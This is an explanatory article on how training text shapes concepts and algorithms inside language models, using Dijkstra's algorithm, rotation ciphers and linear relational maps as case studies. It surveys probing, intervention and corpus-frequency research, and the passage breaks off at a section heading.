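# How pretraining text becomes concepts and algorithms inside a language model

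## What counts as having a concept or an algorithm

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, called its pretraining corpus, which includes web pages, books, code and scientific papers. The corpus contains explanations of thousands of named procedures, such as Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths, the rot-13 cipher, long division and carrying the one. A trained model can usually explain such a procedure on request. It is less clear whether training on the explanations gives the network anything it can compute with. Part of the difficulty is that "the model knows Dijkstra's algorithm" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

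### From text to activations

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The value of −log p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. This objective does not label any passage as a fact or an algorithm.

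Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes each layer as adding the outputs of its attention heads and a small feed-forward network to the list it receives. An attention head moves information between positions, for instance from an early sentence to a later question about it, while the feed-forward network works on one position at a time. The numbers computed while the model runs are called activations, and the numbers that training adjusts, which then stay fixed, are called parameters or weights.

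Developers train language models in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage adds 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers, and a further stage adds long documents. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant or a reasoner through examples of good answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for successful outputs). The midtraining text deliberately includes instructions and written-out reasoning, so even the "base" model that enters post-training has already trained on some of what post-training teaches.

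### Four meanings of "the model knows Dijkstra's algorithm"

Four towns, A, B, C and D, are connected by five one-way roads: A to B (length 1), A to C (4), B to C (2), B to D (6) and C to D (1). The task is to find the shortest route from A to D.

Dijkstra's algorithm keeps track of the shortest distance found so far to each town. It repeatedly takes the nearest town whose distance is not yet final, marks that distance as final, and checks whether going through that town shortens the route to other towns.

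| Town just settled | Best distance to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0) | 1 | 4 | none yet |
| B (1) | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| C (3) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

D then settles at 4, by the route A, B, C, D.

A model can recall an algorithm without applying it to a road network. Asked about Dijkstra's algorithm, it can reply that the method repeatedly settles the nearest unsettled node, or it can write the standard program. In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli and colleagues (2026) argue that when an algorithm's usual implementation is common on the web, writing it is better measured as retrieval than as synthesis. They tested 15 models on 599 problems covering 77 classical algorithms, and accuracy varied considerably between programming languages, even for widely documented algorithms. It should vary less if a model holds the procedure in a language-neutral form. The result therefore fits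 recall of particular texts, though weakness in the rarer languages would produce the same pattern.

In written execution, the model writes out the rows of the table and ends with 4. Each row becomes part of the input for the next, so the network has to do only one round at a time. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) proves that a small transformer, with two layers and one attention head in each, can simulate Dijkstra's algorithm in exactly one step fewer than there are nodes, so three steps for the four towns. The proof constructs the weights but leaves open whether training on ordinary text would produce them.

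If a prompt lists the roads and asks only for the distance, the model would have to execute any algorithm internally. Suppose it immediately outputs 4. We can't tell from the answer alone which method its activations carried out. Adding up each of the three possible routes (7, 5 and 4) and picking the smallest gives 4, and so does the crude rule of always taking the shortest next road, which happens to work here.

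Researchers face this problem in practice. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) studied a related task by training small transformers from scratch on about a million shortest-path problems, on unweighted graphs of up to ten nodes. Their model reached 99.42% accuracy on graphs absent from its training data, yet they found no evidence inside it of Dijkstra's method or its relatives. Its activations placed edges close together or far apart in a pattern that correlates with the spectral decomposition of the line graph, a standard piece of graph mathematics, and it seemed to choose each next node by that distance. When the researchers wrote this method as an ordinary program, it scored 99.32%. The model's whole vocabulary was 16 tokens, ten of them node labels, so it could not have described any way of finding paths. Internal path-finding and recall of a method can therefore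 each occur without the other.

The last meaning of having an algorithm is being able to use it on a problem that does not name it. Suppose a letter in Albanian has to reach a reader of Danish. One translator charges 1 to go from Albanian to Bulgarian; others charge 4 for Albanian to Czech, 2 for Bulgarian to Czech, 6 for Bulgarian to Danish, and 1 for Czech to Danish. What is the cheapest chain? The numbers are the same as in the four-town example, but the words "graph", "path" and "Dijkstra" do not appear in the prompt. A model that solves this, on paper or internally, has connected a situation to a procedure without being given the procedure's name. If a model succeeds only when the prompt includes the word "Dijkstra", its ability to use the algorithm depends on that label.

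Having a concept is similarly ambiguous. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information" that stays recognisable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. For example, the financial sense of "bank" should be the same unit in a news story and in a contract. A model can recall a dictionary definition of envy, but having the concept in a stronger sense requires an internal pattern that recurs whenever a text involves envy, even without the word, and that affects the output.

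In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) looked for such recurrence with four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They wrote pairs of sentences from a shared template, one with the concept and one without. In one example of ambition, a character announces a plan to reach a million followers this year. Simple classifiers distinguished the two kinds of sentence well above chance at every layer after the input in Meta's Llama-3-8B. This addresses recurrence but leaves the effect on the model's output untested.

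### Descriptions and demonstrations

A corpus can contain Dijkstra's algorithm in two forms. A description states how the procedure works:

> At each step, settle the unvisited node with the smallest tentative distance, then update its neighbours.

A demonstration shows the procedure at work, or only its inputs and results, and explains nothing:

> settled B (1): C 4 → 3, D 7. settled C (3): D 7 → 4.

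Source code counts as description because it sets out the procedure, although in a formal language. The program's output is a demonstration. Textbook pages are hard to classify because they contain both.

The training objective is the same for descriptions and demonstrations, but predicting them well takes different abilities. To complete "the smallest tentative", a model only needs to have learnt the phrase. To predict the 3 that follows "C 4 →", it needs to add 1 and 2 and recognize that 3 is less than 4. Training on demonstrations therefore directly rewards doing the computation. Training on descriptions rewards it at most indirectly, and it is an open question how far a network trained on them can learn to carry out the computation they describe. For concepts, the same difference exists between a sentence that defines ambition and one in which somebody shows it.

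### Six kinds of evidence

Researchers have six main ways to connect text in a corpus to what a model can do. These methods differ in what they establish and in how much access they require to the model and its training history.

| Evidence | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in the corpus | Models do better on what appears more often | Whether frequency is the cause, since common material may also be easier | The corpus |
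| Probes: classifiers that read information from activations | The activations carry the information | Whether the model uses it | The weights |
| Internal interventions: changing activations or switching off components during a run | The output depends on the part in question | Whether other parts do the same job; which text gave rise to it | The weights |
| Unlearning: further training that suppresses chosen knowledge | Which abilities fall together | Whether the knowledge is gone or only hard to reach; side damage | The weights |
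| Data attribution: estimating which documents shaped an output, often with a formula called an influence function | Which documents probably mattered most | Whether the ability would be missing without them | The weights and the corpus |
| Data interventions: retraining with chosen text removed or added | The text causes the difference | What changed inside; whether larger models behave alike | The corpus and computing power |

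### Why a successful probe is not enough

To build a probe for the road problem, a researcher would run a model on thousands of small graphs, save the activations at some layer, and fit a classifier that predicts the current best distance to C from them. Accurate predictions would not show that the model runs Dijkstra's algorithm, because the activations also contain the list of roads, and the classifier may compute the distance from that list.

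Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the model has learnt or what the probe has memorised. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and trained the probes again on this "control task". ELMo cannot have learnt these made-up labels, so a probe can predict them well only by memorising which label goes with which word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random labels. A linear probe, which can only weigh and add up the activations, scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but only the linear probe's accuracy is much evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang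 call the gap between the real and control scores *selectivity*, and ranking results by selectivity can reverse their ranking by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label every time. The ideal probe for the control task is therefore a lookup table, and the task barely resembles language. This objection makes the size of the gap between real-task and control-task accuracy harder to interpret, but it doesn't resolve the concern about the probe that scored 92.8% on random labels.

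Even if a probe is perfectly selective, the model may carry the information and never use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested for use by erasing what a probe had found in BERT, a model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. The method trains a linear probe, finds the directions in the activations that the probe relies on, and removes them. (For a single direction w, the activation h becomes h − (h·w / w·w) w.) It repeats this with a fresh probe on what remains until no probe beats guessing the most common answer. BERT then predicts words from the cleaned activations.

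Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much erasing it hurt word prediction. A probe was 85% accurate at telling whether a word starts a phrase, against 59% for guessing, yet word prediction accuracy was 94.0% before that information was erased and 94.2% after. A probe read coarse parts of speech with 92% accuracy, and erasing them cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%.

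Erasing grammatical dependencies lowered the score to 7.1%, but erasing 738 random directions already lowered it to 12.3%, so the drop is not decisive. The phrase result comes from words that BERT could see. When the words were blanked out, as they are in training, erasing phrase boundaries lowered the score by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Barez and colleagues also point out that an unchanged score does not prove that the erased information goes unused, since the model may hold a second copy or have another route to the same output.

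A more recent paper, *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), tracks both how well probes can read a variable from a model's activations and whether the model uses that information as training proceeds. Xun examined six models at eight checkpoints each, which are copies saved at different points in training. Probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint, at step 1,000. Xun then pushed the activations along the direction that the probe used. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the push had no clear effect on the answer; in four early ones it did harm, and in one it helped. Over the same period, the largest model's outputs went from near chance to separating right from wrong answers quite well. The information evidently reached the output by some route, which suggests that a direction can be good for reading a variable but poor for changing the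 model's answer. Xun pushed at only one place in the network and in one direction, so a more elaborate intervention might have succeeded.

However, the information that is easiest to read from a model is sometimes also what the model uses, so a researcher has to check each case. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that next-token training preferentially preserves combinations of input features that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. These combinations become the easiest to read with linear probes, and in the paper's controlled settings they were also the best directions for steering the model.

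### What an intervention adds

The check for an algorithm can be quite specific. At one point in the earlier example, Dijkstra's method has settled B and holds a distance of 3 for C. A researcher who has found the activations that seem to hold this 3 could overwrite them with 8, in practice by copying in the matching activations from a run on a different set of roads. This technique is called activation patching.

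If the model runs Dijkstra's algorithm, D (at 7) is now nearer than C (at 8), so the answer becomes 7, by way of B. If it adds up whole routes, the route through B and C now totals 9, and the shortest is the direct road to C and on to D, at 5. If it always takes the shortest next road, it still goes through both B and C. The three procedures agreed on the original problem but now give three different routes. Internal interventions are therefore stronger evidence than probes about which algorithm a model runs, because they can test a prediction that follows from one explanation but not from its rivals.

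Interventions have limits too. A researcher may find one mechanism and miss others that contribute to the same answer. Barez and colleagues also cite a finding that if researchers allow a complex enough mapping between activations and an algorithm's variables, even a network with random weights can appear to implement whatever algorithm they have in mind. Researchers can guard against this by using simple mappings and making their predictions in advance. Finding out which text produced a mechanism requires the training corpus, because interventions on a finished model can't show where the mechanism came from.

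### Why the corpus has to be public

An outsider can give a closed model the translator puzzle and read its answer. If the answer is right, the model may have solved it as a shortest-path problem, or the same puzzle may have been in its training data, and the outsider can't find out which. Many companies release a model's weights but not its training data. Researchers can use probes, interventions and unlearning on these "open-weight" models, but they still have to guess what the training data contains.

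Guessing what a model was trained on has misled people. Ettinger and colleagues note that the leading open research on reinforcement learning with checkable answers uses open-weight models whose makers do not disclose the pretraining or midtraining data. When that data contains the test questions, rewards unrelated to correctness can raise scores as much as rewards for correct answers.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) supplied the first widely used alternative, a set of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on public text in the same order. The release includes 154 checkpoints per model and tools for reconstructing the exact text of every training step. Xun's experiment used these models. One case study in the paper compared how often relevant terms occur in the corpus with accuracy on tasks that involve them. The correlation appeared only after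 about 45% of training, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, so a study of a single small model would have missed it. Another case study retrained models over the last 7% or 21% of the run with most pronouns changed to feminine forms. A measure of gender bias fell, and because training had been identical up to that point, the changed text was the cause.

The Olmo models, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), extend this openness to larger models and to post-training. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (August 2026) describes how researchers traced a model's social reasoning to its training data and found that writing rich in dialogue had an outsized influence.

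More open models have so far been smaller, and Pythia is now dated. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) notes that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. Olmicro is meant as a newer counterpart, with five models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one eight-GPU machine, so a university group could afford to train it again on an altered corpus. Findings about attention heads in Pythia may not transfer to Olmicro, because four-fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent and carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using full attention.

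## Rotation ciphers and how common they are online

A rotation cipher, also called a shift or Caesar cipher, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. *An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics* (2026) treats the alphabet as a clock with 26 hours, where the cipher rot-k moves every letter forward by k hours. Decoding moves each letter back by k hours. If A is 0 and Z is 25, a coded letter c stands for the plain letter (c − k) mod 26, where "mod 26" here means adding 26 if c − k is negative.

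The word "lazy" becomes "ynml" in rot-13 and "ncba" in rot-2. Decoding them goes like this:

| | 1st letter | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rot-13 text | y (24) | n (13) | m (12) | l (11) |
| subtract 13 | 11 | 0 | −1, so 25 | −2, so 24 |
| rot-2 text | n (13) | c (2) | b (1) | a (0) |
| subtract 2 | 11 | 0 | −1, so 25 | −2, so 24 |
| plain text | l | a | z | y |

A person who can decode rot-13 this way can decode any of the 25 shifts, because only the number subtracted differs. But some shifts are much more common online than others. Members of puzzle forums post hints in rot-13 so that nobody reads them by accident. People who explain ciphers tend to use rot-1, the simplest example, or rot-3, which Julius Caesar used. Researchers can therefore keep the procedure the same and test whether a model is more accurate on the more common shifts.

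### Frequency and accuracy in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, ran this comparison on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI does not publish their training data, so the researchers counted how often each shift appears in C4, a public corpus of web text. They searched for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13", counted each document once, and checked the results by hand because some terms have other meanings (ROT2 is also the name of a gene). Rot-13 was by far the most common shift, about 60 times as common as rot-2 and over 100 times as common as rot-12. Rot-1 and rot-3 were the next most common.

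These are counts of documents that mention a shift, whether or not they contain coded text. The researchers also searched for coded words directly, but found too many accidental matches. For example, "stop" in rot-25 is "rsno", which is also an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. The document counts are good enough to establish a 60-fold difference, but I wouldn't use them to establish small ones.

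Each test prompt included the shift, an example sentence with its coded form, and another coded sentence for the model to decode. The 100 test sentences came from a news site. The models answered without writing out steps, and an answer counted as wrong if any word was wrong.

| Shift | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| rot-1 | 0% | 82% |
| rot-2 | 0% | 2% |
| rot-3 | 0% | 76% |
| rot-13 | 21% | about 50% |
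| all others | 0% | under 3% |

Both models decoded rot-13 significantly better than rot-2 (p < 0.01). When encoding, GPT-4 again did better on rot-13, while GPT-3.5 scored close to zero on both. GPT-4 scored only 2% on rot-2, far below its scores on rot-1 and rot-3. If larger shifts were simply harder, its rot-2 score would fall between those two, so the size of the shift can't explain the low score.

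### Why GPT-4 did worse on the most common shift

Frequency doesn't explain everything either. Based on frequency, rot-13 should have been GPT-4's best shift, but it was the worst of the three that GPT-4 could decode. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents than C4 does. Rot-13 appears mostly in forums, while rot-1 and rot-3 appear mostly in text that explains ciphers, so the order of frequency could be different in a corpus with more textbooks and fewer forum posts.

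Their suggestion is about quantity, but the kind of text might also matter. Tutorials usually print the plain word next to the coded one, while forum posts in rot-13 usually leave out the plain text because they are meant to hide it. A model could become fairly good at predicting such posts by learning which coded letters tend to follow each other, without connecting them to plain letters. A third possibility is that small shifts are easier once a model has seen enough of them.

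GPT-3.5 could decode only rot-13, which is some evidence against all three accounts. If explanations generally taught the cipher better than forum posts did, GPT-3.5 should have learnt rot-1 or rot-3 first, unless its training data was quite different from GPT-4's. To tell these accounts apart, researchers would need to train models on corpora that mention each shift equally often but in different kinds of document.

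### The probability of the answer

The same study found that GPT-4's accuracy also depends on how probable the decoded text is. McCoy and colleagues made less probable versions of their sentences by swapping in unlikely words, and even less probable versions by shuffling the word order. GPT-4's accuracy on rot-13 fell from 51% on the original sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones, although the rule for decoding each letter is the same in both.

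The researchers explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one plain text fits a given coded text, so for a perfect decoder the first factor is zero for every other candidate, and the second makes no difference. A model that is unsure of some letters assigns some probability to several candidates, and the more common phrase then tends to win. For example, GPT-4 decoded "a very beige responsibility" as "a very big responsibility". With rot-10, which it could hardly decode, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Its rot-10 answers averaged 68.4 single-character edits from the correct text, compared with 3.4 for rot-13.

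In rot-13, encoding and decoding are the same operation because 13 + 13 = 26, so the same table of letters works for both. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and encoded only 21%, most likely because decoding produces English and encoding produces gibberish.

### What happens when the model writes out its steps

All these scores come from direct answers. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked models to write a chain of thought, decoding one letter at a time, before giving the whole word. The researchers tested seven-letter strings, from common words to nonsense, in all 25 shifts.

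The design separates three influences by the pattern that each would leave:

- If a model has memorised common shifts, accuracy should peak at 13.
- If it leans on output probability, common words should score higher than nonsense at the same shift.
- If it works through the alphabet and sometimes slips, accuracy should fall as the number of places to move increases.

Rot-13 is especially useful here because it is the most common shift and also needs the most counting. Rot-1 is both common and easy, so a model could score well on it for either reason.

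GPT-4 showed all three patterns. Without written steps, its accuracy was near zero at most shifts. With them, it averaged 32%. Accuracy fell from rot-1 to rot-12, peaked at rot-13, and recovered towards rot-25, which a model can decode by moving one place forward instead of 25 back. On rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of common words and 26% of nonsense strings. In a regression, shift frequency, output probability and the number of places to move each had a significant effect (p < 10⁻¹⁵). Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

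Prabhakar and colleagues also compared GPT-4's written letters with its final answers, for 100 strings of each kind:

| | All written letters right | Final answer right | Final answer right despite a wrong letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| rot-4, common words | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| rot-13, common words | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| rot-4, nonsense | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| rot-13, nonsense | 16 | 26 | 19 |

GPT-4's written steps were worse for rot-13 than for rot-4. It did better on rot-13 because it gave correct final answers that did not follow from those steps. A model can correct a wrong letter in a common word by guessing a plausible word, but this hardly works with nonsense strings. GPT-4 corrected 19 nonsense strings in rot-13 and only one in rot-4. The researchers infer that GPT-4 could also decode rot-13 text directly from memory, without using the written steps.

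In a further test, the researchers replaced letters with numbers in an otherwise equivalent task. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly, so it could subtract and wrap around for any shift. In another test, they told it to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, and its accuracy fell back to about the level of direct answers. GPT-4 could therefore carry out the procedure in writing, with some errors, but telling it to do the same work silently didn't help.

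### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1 was an early model trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated their tests on its preview version. Accuracy on shift ciphers still depended on the probability of the answer, rising from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The frequency of the shift had a much weaker effect. o1 did about equally well on rot-13 and the rare rot-12 when the sentences were highly probable, and a gap appeared only on less probable ones. But it used far more hidden reasoning tokens on rot-12, even where its accuracy was nearly the same, so it seems to have made up for the rarer shift with more reasoning.

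Later models have come close to perfect accuracy on easy text. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested 25 highly probable strings at each of the 25 shifts. When simply asked to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B got 44% right and GPT-4o 80%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini got 94% to 98%, depending on its reasoning-effort setting. A score of 98% across all shifts leaves little room for rare shifts to be much harder. However, the strings were all highly probable, and o1's accuracy had already differed little between common and rare shifts on such text.

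There is less evidence on improbable text. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, gave nonsense words to QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. Its reasoning kept returning to the fact that the decoded text was not English, and it often reached the token limit without an answer. They also tried one nonsense phrase on DeepSeek-R1, which decoded it correctly but failed all five attempts to encode it. Four of the answers had all the right letters but with two neighbours swapped, which looks more like trouble writing out an unfamiliar string than trouble with the cipher.

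Length is a separate source of error, so a model can fail on a long text even when the shift is common. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on shifting letters by one place, and modelled their accuracy as the result of errors that accumulate over the string.

Small models that do not reason at length may also retain traces of how common each shift is online. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) showed models random letters and asked which shift had produced them, so no answer was better than another. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one low shift, which the paper tentatively connects with Caesar's shift of 3. Llama 3.2 3B had more widely spread preferences and leaned towards higher shifts. This is weak evidence about ciphers, because a model might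 just prefer certain numbers.

For reasoning models, the difference in accuracy between common and rare shifts has largely disappeared on ordinary text, but the effect of output probability was still large in o1. Both o1 and o3-mini are much less capable than the models of late 2026. A high score on common words can't show whether the effect persists in newer models, so testing for it would require the same comparison on improbable text.

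### A lookup table or a general procedure?

The results show that when GPT-4 answered directly, it was not applying a single reliable procedure that works equally well for any k. They don't show that it had memorised rot-1, rot-3 and rot-13 and never learnt the general procedure. It may have learnt the procedure but been able to use it only when it wrote out the steps, as its near-perfect score on the number version suggests.

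Accuracy can't show whether a model uses a stored table or a procedure. For rot-13, a table of 26 letter pairs gives the same output on every text as a rule that subtracts 13. Even a perfect score on all 25 shifts would not rule out tables, because 25 of them contain only 650 pairs, which is very little for a network with billions of parameters. A model could also combine tables, decoding rot-4 by undoing rot-1 and then rot-3. A low score could come from a missing table or from a general procedure that often makes mistakes.

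A model might also store whole words, just as people who read enough rot-13 learn to recognise "gur" as "the". Musawi and Lu found some support for this in GPT-4o. When it wrote out its reasoning, it decoded English text with 100% accuracy at a shift of 3, 80% at 6 and 68% at 9. On nonsense words the figures were 28%, 40% and 32%, so the well-known shift of 3 no longer had an advantage. However, they used only 25 texts of each kind, and GPT-4's repairs of nonsense in rot-13 suggest memory for individual letters instead.

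They also asked GPT-4o to write a lookup table before giving its answer. The tables were correct, but only 2% of the answers were correct at a shift of 9. When they asked for a program instead, every program worked, but GPT-4o's own answers were often wrong. Musawi and Lu take this as a sign that GPT-4o had memorised the tables and programs. Whether or not it had, the results show that GPT-4o could state the cipher correctly and then fail to follow it.

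Mistakes can reveal more than scores about how a model decodes a cipher. At shifts from 20 to 23, Prabhakar and colleagues found that many of GPT-4's wrong letters matched what it would get by moving the right number of places in the wrong direction. A procedure that counts along the alphabet could easily make this error, whereas there is no particular reason for a faulty rot-20 table to contain entries from rot-6. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o often misplaced "s" and "t", the 19th and 20th letters, when decoding rot-10, which also looks like a counting error. A stricter test would use a made-up alphabet, given in the prompt, because the training data could not contain a table for it.

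The most direct evidence comes from *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, in which Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma-2 9B false sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5. From these examples, the model learnt to answer 3+3 with 7. They identified six attention heads that carry the "+1" from the examples to the new sum. When they replaced these heads' output with the heads' output on ordinary sums, accuracy on the false sums fell from 86% to zero. They then showed the model letter pairs that follow rot-2, such as c → e and x → z. The same kind of replacement in the same six heads substantially lowered its accuracy on new letters, though not to zero.

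Heads that help with both sums and letters are hard to reconcile with a separate table for rot-2. But the model inferred the shift from examples in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what it would do if asked to decode "rot-2" by name. The heads may only convey that the answer is two places further on, while another part of the network supplies the letter, possibly from a table. Ye and colleagues don't say which training text produced the heads.

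## How often a fact or comparison must appear

McCoy and colleagues had to use C4 as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data. With an open model, researchers can count how often something appears in the actual training data and compare those counts with the model's activations as well as its answers. Much of this work is about simple facts, such as the capital of France.

### One map for a whole relation

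A model could store capitals one by one, so that its route from France to Paris has nothing in common with its route from Italy to Rome. Or it could use one operation for every country. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a very simple operation of this kind, which multiplies by a matrix and adds an offset:

o ≈ βWs + b

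Here s is the list of activations at the last token of the subject, "France", in a middle layer, and o is the list of final-layer activations from which the model predicts the object, "Paris". The matrix W and the offset b are the same for every country. Another relation, such as the instrument a musician plays, has its own W and b. This kind of map is usually called a linear relational embedding, or linear map for short.

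Unlike a probe, the map needs no training. Hernandez and colleagues calculated it from the model itself:

1. They ran the model on a prompt about one subject, after seven worked examples of the same relation.
2. They calculated how much each number in o would change if each number in s changed slightly. This grid of slopes is the Jacobian, J.
3. They repeated this for eight subjects and took averages: W = mean(Jᵢ) and b = mean(oᵢ − Jᵢsᵢ).

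The resulting slopes were too shallow because the model rescales its activations, so the researchers multiplied W by a constant β greater than 1.

They then measured two things on new subjects. *Faithfulness* is how often the map's top prediction matches the model's own. It doesn't matter whether the model is right: if it answers "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, a faithful map also has to give "Sydney". *Causality* tests the map in reverse. To make the model answer "Rome" for France, the researcher calculates

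Δs = W⁻¹(o for Rome − o for Paris)

and adds Δs to the activations for "France" while the model runs. (In practice an approximate inverse works better, because the exact one amplifies noise.) The edit succeeds if the model's top prediction becomes "Rome". Causality is therefore an internal intervention, so it tests whether the model uses the information.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For 48% of the relations, a linear map reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. For almost every relation, edits made using the map succeeded more often than the map reproduced the model's answers, so even an imprecise map was often good enough for editing. But some relations had no usable map. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The researchers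 suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

The maps can also recover facts that the model fails to output. When a prompt repeated a falsehood twice, such as "the capital of England is Oslo", GPT-J nearly always repeated it. Applying the map to the activations for the subject still put the true answer among the top three predictions 71% of the time.

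### Counting subjects and objects together

Some relations have good maps and others have none. To find out why, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared the quality of the maps with how often subject and object appear together in the training data. A co-occurrence counts even if the text doesn't state the fact, as when a restaurant review mentions both France and Paris.

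The study covered GPT-J and two OLMo models. OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could search the text a model had seen by a given checkpoint and compare the count with the map at that checkpoint. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) singles out this study because it looks for the conditions under which linear representations arise, whereas earlier work mostly added examples or counterexamples.

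Good maps formed consistently above about 1,000 to 2,000 co-occurrences in GPT-J and OLMo-7B, and above around 4,000 in OLMo-1B, though some relations had good maps below these thresholds. The thresholds apply to all the pairs in a relation taken together, so a model doesn't necessarily have to read about each capital 1,000 times. The smaller OLMo model needed more co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish a trend with size.

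The stage of training made little difference. A relation's map could form early, while the model was still weak overall, if the relation's pairs had already appeared often enough.

These results are correlations, because Merullo and colleagues did not change how often any pair appeared. They also found that good maps correlate with high accuracy on the relation when the prompt includes examples. Frequency may cause both the good maps and the high accuracy, but common relations might also be easier for other reasons.

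A newer study finds a weaker link with frequency. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, fitted maps for 28 relations in Olmo 3 7B. The map for capital cities was 87.5% faithful and the map for people's fathers only 7.5%. They then ranked the relations by several measures and checked how closely each ranking matched the ranking by faithfulness, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

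| Measure | Rank correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Documents that mention the subject | 0.14 |
| Documents that mention both subject and object | 0.46 |
| Documents that mention the object | 0.57 |
| How readily the subject evokes the answer | 0.74 |

To calculate the last measure, the researchers gave the model a neutral prompt that did not mention capitals, such as "France is known for". They used slopes averaged over other countries to read what the activations for "France" prepared the model to output, and recorded how highly "Paris" ranked. The measure also predicted faithfulness in six other models, though less well.

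This doesn't refute Merullo and colleagues, because their threshold concerns causality, not faithfulness. The two explanations may also be parts of one explanation. "France" may evoke "Paris" because the two names appear together so often, in which case the last measure would be a step between frequency and the map. Settling this would require an experiment that changes how often the names appear together.

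Frequency may also matter for individual facts within a relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested the map on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and whose capital the model could name. The map gave the right capital for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 that the researchers had added, which are rarer in text. It gave Paris for both Ivory Coast and Morocco. The sample is small, but the errors are consistent with the map working less well for countries that the model has seen less often.

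They used the same countries to test which part of the map represents "capital of". Combining the offset for capitals with the matrix for largest cities still produced the capitals of 12 countries, as many as the original map. The offset alone produced none. The offset therefore seems to determine which relation the map computes, while the matrix supplies information about the country that more than one relation can use. So the model has a reusable component, but W doesn't store a separate "capital" operation.

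### Estimating counts in a hidden corpus

Merullo and colleagues also used the quality of a language model's linear maps to predict how often a term appeared in its pretraining data. Their regression model's error stayed low when they applied it to a different language model with a different corpus. In principle, an analyst could therefore estimate what a developer's secret corpus contains.

To make predictions, the method needs only a stable correlation between frequency and good maps, whether or not frequency causes them. But the analyst needs the model's activations, so the method would work on an open-weight model with undisclosed data and not on one available only through a chat window. It could also give wrong predictions for relations like "father of", where the maps are poor even for people the corpus mentions often.

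### Why common and useful patterns become linear

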